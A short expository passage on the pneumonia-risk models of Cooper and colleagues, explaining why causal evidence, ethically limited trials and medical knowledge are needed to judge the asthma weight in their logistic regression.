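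To find out whether a rule is a sound guide to action, researchers need evidence about what the action causes. Cooper and colleagues wanted any system based on their models to be carefully validated, preferably in randomised trials. Such a trial could randomly assign patients to home or hospital if both the model and their doctors considered them low-risk. It could not include patients with asthma because, as Caruana pointed out in 2017, randomly sending them home would be unethical. Researchers could instead compare hospitals that differ in how readily they admit patients with asthma to intensive care, but those hospitals may also differ in many other ways.

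For asthma, medical knowledge was therefore the best guide available. The researchers knew from it that the weight in their logistic regression should not be negative, and they could set it to zero or make it positive. But they could not determine from their data how large a positive weight should be.
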